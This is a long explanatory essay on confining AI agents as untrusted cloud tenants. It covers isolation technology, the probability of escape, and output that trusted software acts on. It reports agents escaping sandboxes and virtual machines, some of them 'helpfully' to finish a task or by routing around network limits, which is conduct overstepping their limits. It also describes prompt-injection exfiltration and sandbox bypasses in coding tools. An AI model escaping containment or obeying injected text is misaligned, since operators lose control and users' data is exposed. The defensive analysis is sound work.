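# Treating AI agents as untrusted tenants, and where that stops working

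## What an untrusted tenant is and what the model assumes

The tenant model is an approach to computer security in which an organisation confines an AI agent the way a cloud company confines a customer's program. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. Cloud companies rent computing to strangers. They cannot inspect every program their customers upload, and they know a few of those customers are criminals, so they assume any program may be hostile and limit what it can reach. The company is the operator, which runs the machines and sets the limits. The customer is an untrusted tenant, a party whose programs run on those machines and whom the operator treats as possibly hostile.

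By 2026, engineers at cloud companies, AI laboratories and security firms were treating AI agents as untrusted tenants. This approach is appealing because the tools for handling such tenants are mature, and engineers can use them without first deciding whether a given model is trustworthy. How well it works depends on how closely an agent resembles the customers operators built those tools for.

### How strangers share a machine

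Kubernetes, an open-source system that many operators use to run programs across groups of machines, has no single definition of a tenant. In its guide to sharing machines, *Multi-tenancy*, a tenant may be a team inside one company or a customer of a software vendor. The guide uses "hard" multi-tenancy for cases where tenants do not trust each other and the operator must stop them from, for example, stealing each other's data. Public clouds are the clearest example. Amazon Web Services (AWS) Lambda runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers, and by 2020 it was handling trillions of requests a month, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). A separate computer for each program would cost far too much, so programs from different customers run on the same hardware.

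An isolation boundary keeps tenants apart by limiting what each program can reach. The kind that uses the fewest computing resources is the container. Every computer has a kernel, the core of its operating system, which controls memory, files and the network. Programs get access to these through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Containers give each program its own view of the files, the running processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel, so a bug in it is a flaw in every tenant's boundary. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a flaw in Linux. An attacker's program opened a particular file, used several threads to trigger a timing error, and so gained control of a page of memory that belonged to the system. An attacker with that access can often go on to take control of the whole machine.

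gVisor is an open-source project that deals with the shared kernel by putting a second one in front of it. A component named the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and carries them out with its own code. No call passes straight through to the host, the machine underneath. The Sentry itself may make only a small set of calls to the real kernel, and it cannot open new network sockets there unless the operator switches on a mode that uses the host's own networking. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry first and then find another flaw within reach of those few calls. Engineers call this design a user-space kernel. It costs speed: *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) reports high overheads on system calls and slower reading and writing of data.

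Virtual machines go further, because each one runs its own complete kernel and processor features separate it from its neighbours. For a long time they started too slowly and used too much memory to suit programs that run for a fraction of a second. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, describe the traditional choice between strong security with high overhead and weaker security with low overhead as unacceptable to a public cloud. In response, these AWS engineers built Firecracker, software that creates small, fast-starting virtual machines called microVMs. They made it light largely by leaving out features, such as support for displays, speakers and USB devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, an established program for the same job, has more than 1.4 million.

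AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* says a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and has less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, so one server can hold thousands and each customer program can have its own. The announcement also says that AWS regards a customer's workload as both "sacred", meaning the operator must not touch it, and "malicious", meaning the operator must defend against it. Kata Containers, a separate open-source project, protects containerized software in the same way by running it inside lightweight virtual machines.

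Isolating a hostile program's memory and processor does not stop it from sending stolen data or attacking others over the network. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, and by default every pod in a cluster can communicate with every other pod. The Kubernetes project recommends that operators who need strict separation first block all of this traffic, then allow what each tenant needs. For outbound traffic, operators use an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations a confined program may contact. In the strictest setup in Anthropic's deployment guide for its coding agent, the virtual machine has no external network connection. Every request goes through a private channel to a proxy, a relay program on the host, which forwards only requests to destinations on the allowlist.

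Operators also give each workload its own credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a request has permission. They limit these credentials to the tenant's own resources, a practice known as least privilege. The Kubernetes documentation ranks this above every other protection for the cluster's controls, because a tenant who could alter other tenants' settings could switch off the remaining protections. In a stricter version, the workload never holds the credential. It sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key on the way out, so the workload has no key to leak.

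### Agents, harnesses and prompt injection

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Software around the model first assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions (such as the user's location) and the request. The model continues this text, and the continuation may contain a tool call, here a query to a weather service. The software finds the call, runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with a call that writes the spreadsheet, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches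 its limit on steps.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* uses the word more broadly, for everything in an agent except the model, but the narrower sense makes it easier to see where an isolation boundary lies. The model often runs on its developer's remote server, and only its output reaches the machine the operator wants to protect. An operator can therefore confine the harness and the tools together, or the tools alone.

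Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put the harness, the credentials and the code that the model wrote into one container. An attacker could then obtain the credentials just by getting the model to read out the contents of its own environment. The engineers later moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where the model's code could not reach them. They considered only narrowing what each credential allowed, but that would have relied on a guess about what a model could not do with a limited credential, and the models kept improving.

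An attacker steers an agent in this way by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. David C explains that a model receives instructions and material as one stream of text and has no built-in way to separate them, so developers may never be able to prevent the attack completely. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions, and advises developers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

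### The case for treating agents as tenants

*The Untrusted Tenant* (Zenla and Huang, July 2026) sets out the argument at length. Zenla has a commercial interest in the conclusion as chief technology officer of Edera, which sells isolation software, but that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

The argument begins with the claim that a model's output is untrusted data. The model generates it at the moment of use, so nobody has reviewed it, and outside text may have shaped it. A harness that acts on this output is running untrusted code, which cloud operators have long experience doing safely. The argument doesn't require an attacker or ill will. Zenla and Huang cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in 2025 using access it already had.

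Whether a model is safe depends on its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and nobody can fully guarantee that it is. But the machine around the model determines what it can reach, so an operator can enforce limits by closing a network route or withholding a key. Zenla and Huang hold that focusing on access turns an open research question into an engineering one.

Zenla and Huang want engineers to fix ambient authority, which is permission that a program holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs it. Kubernetes places a credential in every pod by default. The address where a cloud machine fetches information about itself, often including further credentials, tends to stay reachable unless someone blocks it. An agent may therefore start with access that nobody decided to give it. Zenla and Huang regard prompt-injection filters and checks on individual tools as treating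 symptoms. If a credential covers one task and expires with the session, an attacker gains little by stealing it, whatever method they use.

They make six recommendations:

- Treat every agent as an untrusted tenant, with its own isolation boundary and a kernel it does not share.
- Deny network access by default, and give each agent an egress allowlist with the handful of destinations it needs.
- Remove standing credentials. Issue narrow, short-lived ones for each session, so that a leaked credential expires by itself and investigators can trace every action to a session.
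- Start each session in a clean environment, so that stray files and poisoned memory do not build up.
- Before deployment, work out what the agent could touch if it went completely wrong, and reduce that until the answer is acceptable.
- Assume that a breach will happen, and build controls that hold even when the agent is simply mistaken.

A conventional cloud tenant can sometimes reuse credentials across sessions, but Zenla and Huang think an agent needs separate ones for each session, because its behaviour varies from run to run and investigators could not otherwise reconstruct who did what. They also want the boundary designed as if the agent were compromised from the first request, since an agent generates its actions as it runs, leaving no finished program to inspect and approve.

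Other engineers hold much the same view. In April 2026 Superuser, an OpenInfra community publication, reported on a panel where Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA said that operators know which databases an ordinary service contacts and how much memory it uses, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on what it has read and done before. Xu Wang, the founder of Kata Containers, applied the public cloud's rule that code nobody can vouch for should be treated as untrusted. But Janet Kuo of Google thought an agent that just summarises text might need only a standard container. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary, regardless of whether an attacker's text or the model's own error turned it hostile.

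Some of this is already routine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company runs code that Claude writes in the chat product inside gVisor containers, with files that last for one session, to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers safe from one another. The Kubernetes project is developing Agent Sandbox, which gives each agent an environment that gVisor or Kata can isolate (Kubernetes, 2026). Sandboxing seems less common on developers' own computers. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox, but he recruited respondents largely through his own networks and treats the figure as anecdotal.

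Supporters of the model disagree about which boundary is good enough. Zenla and Huang insist on hardware separation and think overhead is no longer a valid objection, since microVMs now start in a fraction of a second. The developers of gVisor, who now present it as *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, answer that microVMs still waste memory when idle and start more slowly than containers, and that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system safer. Both sides have a product or project to promote, and the tenant model can accommodate either boundary.

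More depends on their shared claim that an operator can enforce limits on what an agent can reach. This claim is sound for anything the operator can list, such as network addresses, folders and keys. It is weaker for what an agent can do with those items. For example, an agent allowed to send email can also bring about whatever it can persuade its correspondents to do.

### The seven assumptions

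Cloud confinement also relies on facts about tenants that operators seldom need to mention. No standard lists them. The seven below are drawn from how operators set up shared machines and what they rely on when they do. An agent may differ from an ordinary tenant on any of them.

1. *The boundary holds whatever program runs inside it.* Operators do not vet the programs they host, so the boundary has to withstand the worst of them. AWS's rule that every workload counts as malicious expresses the assumption exactly. It is easier to live by when few tenants have the skill and patience to search for a way out.

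2. *The operator treats what it lets out as data.* A tenant's program produces a file or a web page, and the operator stores it or passes it along without acting on the contents. People deploy agents largely in order to act on what they produce. Even an agent's logs raise the problem. Kaiser doubted on the panel that operators could rely on an agent's account of itself, and Kuo described monitoring that observes the sandbox from outside.

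3. *Tenants share no purpose.* Hard multi-tenancy protects tenants from each other, and a customer normally has no reason to help a stranger past the operator's limits. Agents frequently work in teams. Agent Sandbox gives each one a stable network name precisely so that agents can find and talk to each other.

4. *A tenant's credentials reach only its own things.* When a cloud customer's program runs amok with the customer's keys, the customer bears most of the loss. An agent usually holds keys to things that belong to someone else. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied need their users' files and account credentials to be of any use, and some engineers accordingly prefer to compare an agent with an insider, someone with authorised access who could harm the organisation on purpose or by mistake.

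5. *The rules bind whether or not the tenant has read them.* A firewall drops a forbidden packet even if the sender has never heard of the rule, and it drops the packet just the same if the sender has studied the rule closely. Pirch and colleagues accordingly grant their attacker full knowledge of an agent's source code and default settings, as is customary in operating-system security. Many of the rules for an agent, however, are sentences in its instructions, and later text can override those.

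6. *The tenant has no influence over the operator's staff.* Where a software vendor serves many customers from one cluster, Kubernetes notes, the customers have no access to the cluster and never see it. The administrators do not take advice on its settings from the programs inside. An agent may spend its working day in conversation with the very people who decide what it may do.

7. *The tenant is a customer whom the operator can identify and hold to a contract.* A cloud customer has an account, a means of payment and terms of service to observe, and the operator can suspend the account or go to court. Credentials for each session, as Zenla and Huang propose, would let an operator trace an action to the session that took it. A session has no money to lose and signs nothing.

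Hostile human tenants sometimes break these assumptions too. Criminals rent servers under false names with stolen cards, run many accounts for a single purpose, and impersonate other people in calls to support desks. The technical boundary is also imperfect against people. gVisor's developers cite a processor-level flaw that also affected Xen, a widely used system for running virtual machines, and another, L1TF, that could let a program in one virtual machine attack a neighbour on the same processor core. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a skilled attacker who escapes a container may use the permissions of the management software on that machine to reach tenants on others. Clouds remain usable because hostile tenants are a small minority and operators have ways to find and remove them. One agent that escapes its container or misuses a key is therefore weak evidence against the tenant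 model. Stronger evidence would be that agents break an assumption more often than real tenants do, hostile ones included, or in ways that the operator's usual remedies do not reach.

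## Isolation boundaries against a workload that keeps trying

The tenant model's first assumption is that an isolation boundary will hold no matter what program runs inside it. The boundaries in common use have all had flaws, and cloud operators have accepted this because few customers look for them. An agent may look for hours, either because someone told it to or because the boundary is keeping it from finishing its task.

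### What an ideal boundary would guarantee

An ideal boundary would make one statement true: for every program that could run inside it, the program's effects outside stay within a fixed interface. The interface is whatever the operator has decided to permit, such as writing to one folder, contacting three network addresses and using a set amount of memory. If E(P) is the set of effects that a program P can have outside the boundary, and I is the interface, the statement is:

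E(P) ⊆ I, for every program P

Such a guarantee covers every program, including an agent that reads an error message and tries something else instead of following steps its author wrote. Everything an agent does inside the boundary is a sequence of requests, such as to open a file or connect to an address. Adapting means choosing the next request based on the replies to earlier ones. If no sequence of requests leads outside the interface, no way of choosing requests will lead outside it either. This also holds when the model runs on a remote server and only its tool calls reach the sandbox, because the guarantee covers every series of calls the model could send.

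The guarantee doesn't depend on motive either. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox comes close to this ideal on a small scale. Anthropic's engineers note that it works equally well against a user, an attacker or a model that found an unexpected route to its goal. The guarantee doesn't establish whether the permitted effects are harmless.

Operators have no guarantee that the boundaries they put around agents will hold against every program. A container depends on the Linux kernel. A virtual machine depends on its hypervisor, the software that creates and runs it, and on the processor underneath. All of these contain flaws, and a single exploitable one means that some program can get out, even if nobody has noticed the flaw yet. In practice, the most operators can say is that nobody has found such a program so far. How reassuring that is depends on how skilled the searchers were, how much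 effort each attempt took and how many attempts they made. Adaptation matters a great deal because trying something, reading the result and trying again is a good way to search.

### Small chances and many attempts

Suppose each attempt to escape succeeds with probability p. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

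1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of an escape is nearly 10% after 1,000 attempts, about 63% after 10,000, and about 86% after 20,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 20,000 attempts, an operator would need a boundary that fails less than once in about 2 million attempts.

Twenty thousand is a realistic number. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *OpenAI内部，AI建立了三代“文明”* (2026) that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel for one security test in July 2026.

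The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Sometimes this helps the operator. For example, there might be a 1% chance that a boundary contains a flaw an agent would find in one attempt out of 100, and a 99% chance that it contains nothing the agent could find. A single attempt would still succeed 1 time in 10,000. But the chance that at least one of 20,000 attempts succeeds would be only about 1%, because in most cases there is nothing to find.

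Anthropic's figures for prompt injection show a milder version of this. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would have been 9.5%. It is lower plausibly because attacks never succeed in some test scenarios and succeed early in others, so many later attempts add nothing.

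An operator who knows only p therefore can't tell whether 20,000 attempts carry a risk of 1% or 86%, because that depends on whether the software contains a flaw the agent can find.

Agents are more likely to escape if they share discoveries. Suppose an escape requires two separate discoveries, and an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each. An agent working alone must make both, so its chance is 1 in 10,000, and 500 such agents have about a 5% chance of producing an escape. If each agent instead leaves its discovery where the next one can read it, the group needs only one agent to make the first discovery and a later one to make the second. The chance of an escape within 500 attempts then rises to about 96%. The individual agents are no more skilled, but their attempts are no longer independent because each one starts where the others left off.

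Once an agent has found a way to escape, it can pass the method to other agents, and each of them can then use it on every machine running the same software. In the incident that reached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, according to iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

### What a skilled attempt costs now

The best measurements for containers come from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026). Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built 18 containers, each with a known weakness. The weakness was either a careless setting or an unpatched flaw in the kernel or container software. They ran each container inside a virtual machine to confine any agent that escaped. They told the agent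 to escape, but not which weakness its container had.

Many attempts cost around $1, so 20,000 would cost about $20,000. Spending more also raised a model's success rate, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the text it could process. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, escaped in 56% of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped from each of the 18 containers at least once in five tries, although it had a much larger budget.

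These results show that a capable agent will probably find a known weakness if one is present. They don't measure the chance of escaping from a well-run container, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and nobody was watching for attacks. Marchand and colleagues also warn that if no agent succeeds within a given budget, there may still be a flaw that a larger budget would expose.

A virtual machine should be a harder test, since the program inside has its own kernel. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) is an account by an engineer at that security firm, who asked a preview of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. The engineer counts three escapes:

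- About an hour into the first round, the agent tried an attack on a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier, and the whole computer froze. The attack had not worked cleanly, so this is an escape only on a generous count.
- The engineer installed the available updates. The agent then got out by combining flaws for which fixes existed but had not reached that version of Linux.
- The engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code and left out unneeded features. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches that failed, and got out using four flaws. Three were zero-days, meaning that the software's maintainers did not yet know about them.

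The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the result in September in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026), with the verdict "It won't work". One commenter replied that a proper sandbox would have blocked the agent's online research, and doubted that the agent would have got far without it. Blocking research would surely have slowed the agent, particularly in the first two rounds, but it would have helped less in the last, since the agent could not have looked up flaws that nobody had reported. The engineer also made the agent's task easier by running an old Linux release with some processor protections turned off, although the final escape did not rely on the missing protections.

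The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, AWS's microVM software. Trail of Bits' engineer thinks it might have succeeded with more time, but calls Firecracker a substantially harder target. Firecracker is probably harder to escape because it leaves out so many features, and even a feature that almost nobody uses can give an agent a way out. Another commenter on Schneier's blog quoted Paolo Bonzini, who helps maintain the virtual machine software in the test, as saying that one of the flaws was in a feature "only needed for Windows XP/2003".

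The agent did freeze the computer running Firecracker, through kernel flaws that newer versions of Linux had already fixed. This also violates the ideal guarantee, because freezing the host is an effect outside the interface. In a cloud, it would stop every other customer's workloads on that machine.

AISI's result from December 2026 concerns a whole company network rather than a sandbox, but it gives the clearest measure of what a long, skilled attack takes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest simulated network the institute has built. Unlike earlier simulations, which contained a weakness for the model to find, Zero Energy had no planted route in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its designers had worked through the likely threats and had the design reviewed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew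 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the work took five months and involved the security firm SpecterOps.

OpenAI's two newest models broke in every time they completed a run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
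| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. These conditions matter less for an operator deciding how to confine an agent. The operator has already given the agent access to a machine, so it doesn't have to break in first. The operator also shouldn't count on safeguards that train a model to refuse, because a boundary is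 meant to hold when those fail.

Irregular, another evaluator, reached a more moderate conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every test of finding and exploiting flaws, but it had no success against fully hardened targets. It passed only 52% of the tests of evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. The two evaluators' findings are compatible, because a network with a setup error and no defenders is not fully hardened. Together they suggest that agents have become much better at getting through defences but hardly any better at doing so unnoticed.

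Cheaper models are catching up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI's attempts on an earlier, easier simulated network cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the openly available GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 on that network, and open models trailed the leading closed ones by around seven months. A less able model has a smaller p, but someone paying $1.19 per attempt can afford a much larger n.

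### Standard parts held while home-made parts failed

Anthropic's experience of running agents for its customers is more encouraging. Its engineers report that the gVisor, hypervisors and seccomp (a Linux feature that blocks system calls a program doesn't need) used in its products have all been dependable. Flaws turned up instead in code the company had written itself. A proxy meant to enforce an egress allowlist let files leave through an approved destination. In three cases reported by outside researchers, Anthropic's coding agent ran code from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder.

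The engineers advise being wary of custom components because attackers have been testing the standard ones for many years, and the maintainers have fixed what they found. A component that a company wrote last spring has not had years of such testing. The arithmetic also supports their advice. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 10,000 attempts and a custom proxy once in 100, and that either failure is enough to let data out. The combined chance is about 1.01% per attempt. Replacing the sandbox with a perfect one would lower it only to 1%.

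The hypervisor in the Trail of Bits test failed repeatedly, but it was a different product and was under more pressure. The Trail of Bits agent did nothing but push against the boundary for hours, whereas most of Anthropic's agents were doing ordinary work and only some ever pushed against it. Anthropic's record is good evidence that standard components withstand the agents people use today for everyday tasks, but weaker evidence about an agent that has a reason to get out and a day to spend trying.

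Operators can influence most of the quantities in the formula. Using a smaller boundary, such as Firecracker's, and installing updates promptly reduce p. Trail of Bits' engineer now considers a Linux distribution that ships updates quickly a requirement, because agents turn published fixes into attacks faster than slower distributions deliver the fixes. Limiting session length reduces the number of attempts, and starting each session from a clean environment prevents later sessions from using what earlier ones found.

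Failed attempts also tend to be easy to notice. In the longer container tests by Marchand and colleagues, the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures, typically because the agent had broken it. The researchers note that in a real deployment such a crash would attract attention and end the attempt. The engineer at Trail of Bits kept restarting the computer so that the agent could continue. Stopping the session after the first freeze and investigating the cause would have prevented the later escapes.

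An operator has to be able to see what an agent is doing, and strong isolation can get in the way. When Anthropic put one of its desktop products inside a virtual machine, its business customers found that their security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs from the virtual machine afterwards, but its engineers acknowledge that this is not the same as live monitoring.

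None of these remedies is new, and an expert team could always have found the flaws in a virtual machine. But agents can do the same kind of search for a few hundred dollars or less, and anyone running many agents may start one by accident.

### Whether agents are adversaries

The developers of Sandlock, a lightweight sandbox for agents, argued in *AI Agent Sandboxes Got Security Wrong* (April 2026) that agents are not adversaries and that heavy isolation addresses the wrong threat. Wang and Zheng make the technical case for this alternative in *Sandlock* (2026). Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind the software.

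Wang and Zheng start with an agent on a programmer's own computer, where it may run dozens of short commands a minute alongside the programmer's source code and private keys. The likely accidents are a command deleting the wrong files, reading a key or contacting an attacker's server. A virtual machine doesn't prevent any of these if the files, the key and the network connection are inside it with the agent, as they often have to be for the agent to do its job.

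Sandlock instead limits each command separately. The Linux kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, and a supervising program makes decisions that depend on what the command is doing, such as which web address it is requesting. A programmer can also split a task into stages, so that the stage that reads private data has no network access. Starting a command this way takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for Firecracker and 300 for the container system Docker in the same comparison. A 300-millisecond delay matters when it recurs dozens of times a minute, and people tend to switch off protection that slows them down.

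This criticism is right about where much of the harm occurs. In two of the incidents Anthropic says it learned the most from, data left by a permitted path, and a stronger sandbox would not have stopped either incident.

An agent that isn't hostile may still try to escape if the boundary prevents it from finishing its task. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that kept looking for other ways to connect to the internet after its permitted route stopped working. In the container tests, where models were told to escape, they found four routes that Marchand and colleagues had not intended to leave open. Persistence varies between models. GPT-5.2 gave up before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts,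 while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

In the formula, intent mostly affects n, because a thief tries every time and a well-meaning agent tries only when something is in its way. Intent has little effect on p for an agent of a given skill, since a kernel flaw works equally well for a thief and for an agent trying to finish a spreadsheet. The difference in n is large for one programmer and small for a company that runs agents at scale. If only one session in 1,000 leads an agent to try to get past the boundary, 20 million sessions will still produce 20,000 attempts.

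An operator also can't be sure that a benign agent will stay benign, because prompt injection can make it serve an attacker's purposes. Wang and Zheng assume that an attacker may influence the code in the sandbox, and they don't rely on recognising dangerous programs by name, because an attacker can rename them.

Sandlock trusts the host's kernel completely and excludes kernel flaws from the threats it addresses. It acknowledges that for hostile programs from many customers, a microVM "remains the right answer". Excluding kernel flaws was reasonable for a single programmer's computer when exploiting them took rare skill, but it is harder to defend now that a model can build such an attack within an hour or so.

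Operators can combine the two approaches. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum for isolation, with further restrictions on the container inside it. Sandlock needs no administrator privileges, so it could supply such restrictions inside a microVM. Its rules would deal with everyday accidents, and the microVM would protect the host if the agent found a flaw in the kernel that enforces those rules.

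## Files and network requests that are allowed out

Even a perfect isolation boundary has to let some things out, because an agent may need to download code, call a model, query a database or upload its result. Tuttle (2026), writing for the cloud company Vercel, points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that cutting off the network altogether makes many of these jobs impractical. The operator therefore has to decide what may leave. The tenant model's second assumption is that the operator can treat whatever leaves as data.

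### Output that others act on

A cloud host has no use for the contents of a customer's web page, so it can safely treat the page as data. Visitors' browsers will run any hostile code in the page, but browser makers have long assumed that any page might be hostile, so they confine its code.

People and programs act on an agent's output. A developer runs code the agent wrote, a program loads settings it changed, and a manager believes its report. Each has permissions that the agent lacks. If the agent's output determines what one of them does, the agent can, without leaving its sandbox, bring about anything that person or program can do.

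An operator can work out how far an agent's influence extends by listing the agent and every program and person that acts on something it writes or sends. The operator then adds every program and person that acts on what those produce, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The real boundary encloses the agent and all the programs and people on the list, and the agent could reach at most what their combined permissions allow.

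The agent will usually reach less than that, because output rarely gives complete control over its reader. A program that runs a file gives the file's author all its permissions, but one that accepts only a whole number from 1 to 100 gives the author a choice of 100 outcomes. How much control the author has over a person depends on how carefully that person reads.

Advice on confining agents tends not to cover what happens outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing coding agents excludes the risks of wrong or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. Zenla and Huang start from the claim that a model's output is untrusted, but they apply it to the harness that acts on the output. None of their six recommendations directly covers a program outside the sandbox that later reads the agent's files. Their advice to work out what an agent could touch would cover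 such a program only if the operator also counts everything that reads those files.

### Coding agents that stayed inside their sandboxes

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors agents on developers' computers. In almost every case, they say, the agent could get past its sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that trusted software outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

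Four of the seven findings fit this description closely:

- In Cursor, the agent altered the project's copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The editor's Python extension, which was outside the sandbox, ran the altered copy while checking which interpreters were available.
- Cursor also ran commands from a settings file in the project folder, where the agent could write.
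- Cursor's extension for Git, the system that tracks changes to code, ran a command that the agent had placed in the project's Git settings.
- In Antigravity, the agent wrote a task file that the editor later ran by itself.

In a fifth, closely related finding, agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could contact Docker's background service, which had far more access to the computer than they did and would carry out their requests. The other two findings were mistakes in the sandboxes' own rules. Codex approved a Git command because its name looked harmless, without checking what the command's options could make it do. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed anything its designers had not blocked.

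Cursor's developers and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would first need a developer to trust a poisoned project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the Antigravity flaws and that trusting such a project is an everyday risk with these tools. Google's reasoning makes sense if the agent behaves well until an attacker reaches it. But under the tenant model, operators assume the agent is hostile from its first request, so it doesn't matter how hard it is to deliver a prompt injection.

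### Who reads one project folder

Consider a coding agent whose sandbox works flawlessly. The agent has no network access and no credentials, and it can write only to the folder of the project it is working on. The readers of that folder might include these:

| Reader | What it does with the folder | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's Python extension | Looks for an interpreter and may run the one it finds | Whatever the developer's account can reach |
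| Editor's Git extension | Scans the project and its Git settings, which can name commands to run | The same |
| Task runner and hooks | Run the commands listed in project settings | The same |
| The agent's next session | Loads saved notes and instructions | Whatever that session may use |
| Build server | Installs the code's dependencies, then compiles and tests it | The build network, and often keys for publishing software |
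| Colleague | Reads the change and the agent's description of it | Authority to approve the change |
| Production server | Runs the finished program | Customers' data |

Suppose the agent changes a dozen files, one of which is an editor setting. Cohen and colleagues note that a program on the developer's computer may pick up a new file microseconds after the agent writes it, before the developer has looked at it. The program runs with the developer's permissions, and a developer's computer often holds source code, login keys for other machines, cloud tokens and the right to publish packages. If the setting causes the editor to publish a package, the change can affect everyone who installs it, even though the agent wrote only to its own folder.

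Files that an agent saves in one session can also affect its next one. Anthropic's engineers warn that an injected instruction may end up in an agent's saved memory or a project's instruction file, and the agent then reloads it every time it starts. Zenla and Huang recommend a clean environment for each session, but the project folder has to carry over because it contains the work.

People can do harm by acting on an agent's output, even when nothing runs automatically. In *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories*, Raina and Singh (2026) describe an AI code reviewer that invented a security vulnerability and recommended dangerous fixes. Only text left the agent, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. A developer who applied the fixes would have done the damage with their own permissions. Raina and Singh wrote for Docker, which makes sandboxes for agents, and they too hold that a confined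 agent's output needs checking.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Approved network addresses create the same problem. Anthropic's Cowork is an agent for general office work that runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its egress allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's models and services. Cowork cannot work without that address, so it belonged on the list.

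PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. The security firm gave the agent a document containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. The agent then uploaded one of the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account without needing anyone's approval. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. The firm used Claude Haiku for this demonstration and got the same outcome in a different test with Opus 4.5, which is more resistant to prompt injection. PromptArmor says Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

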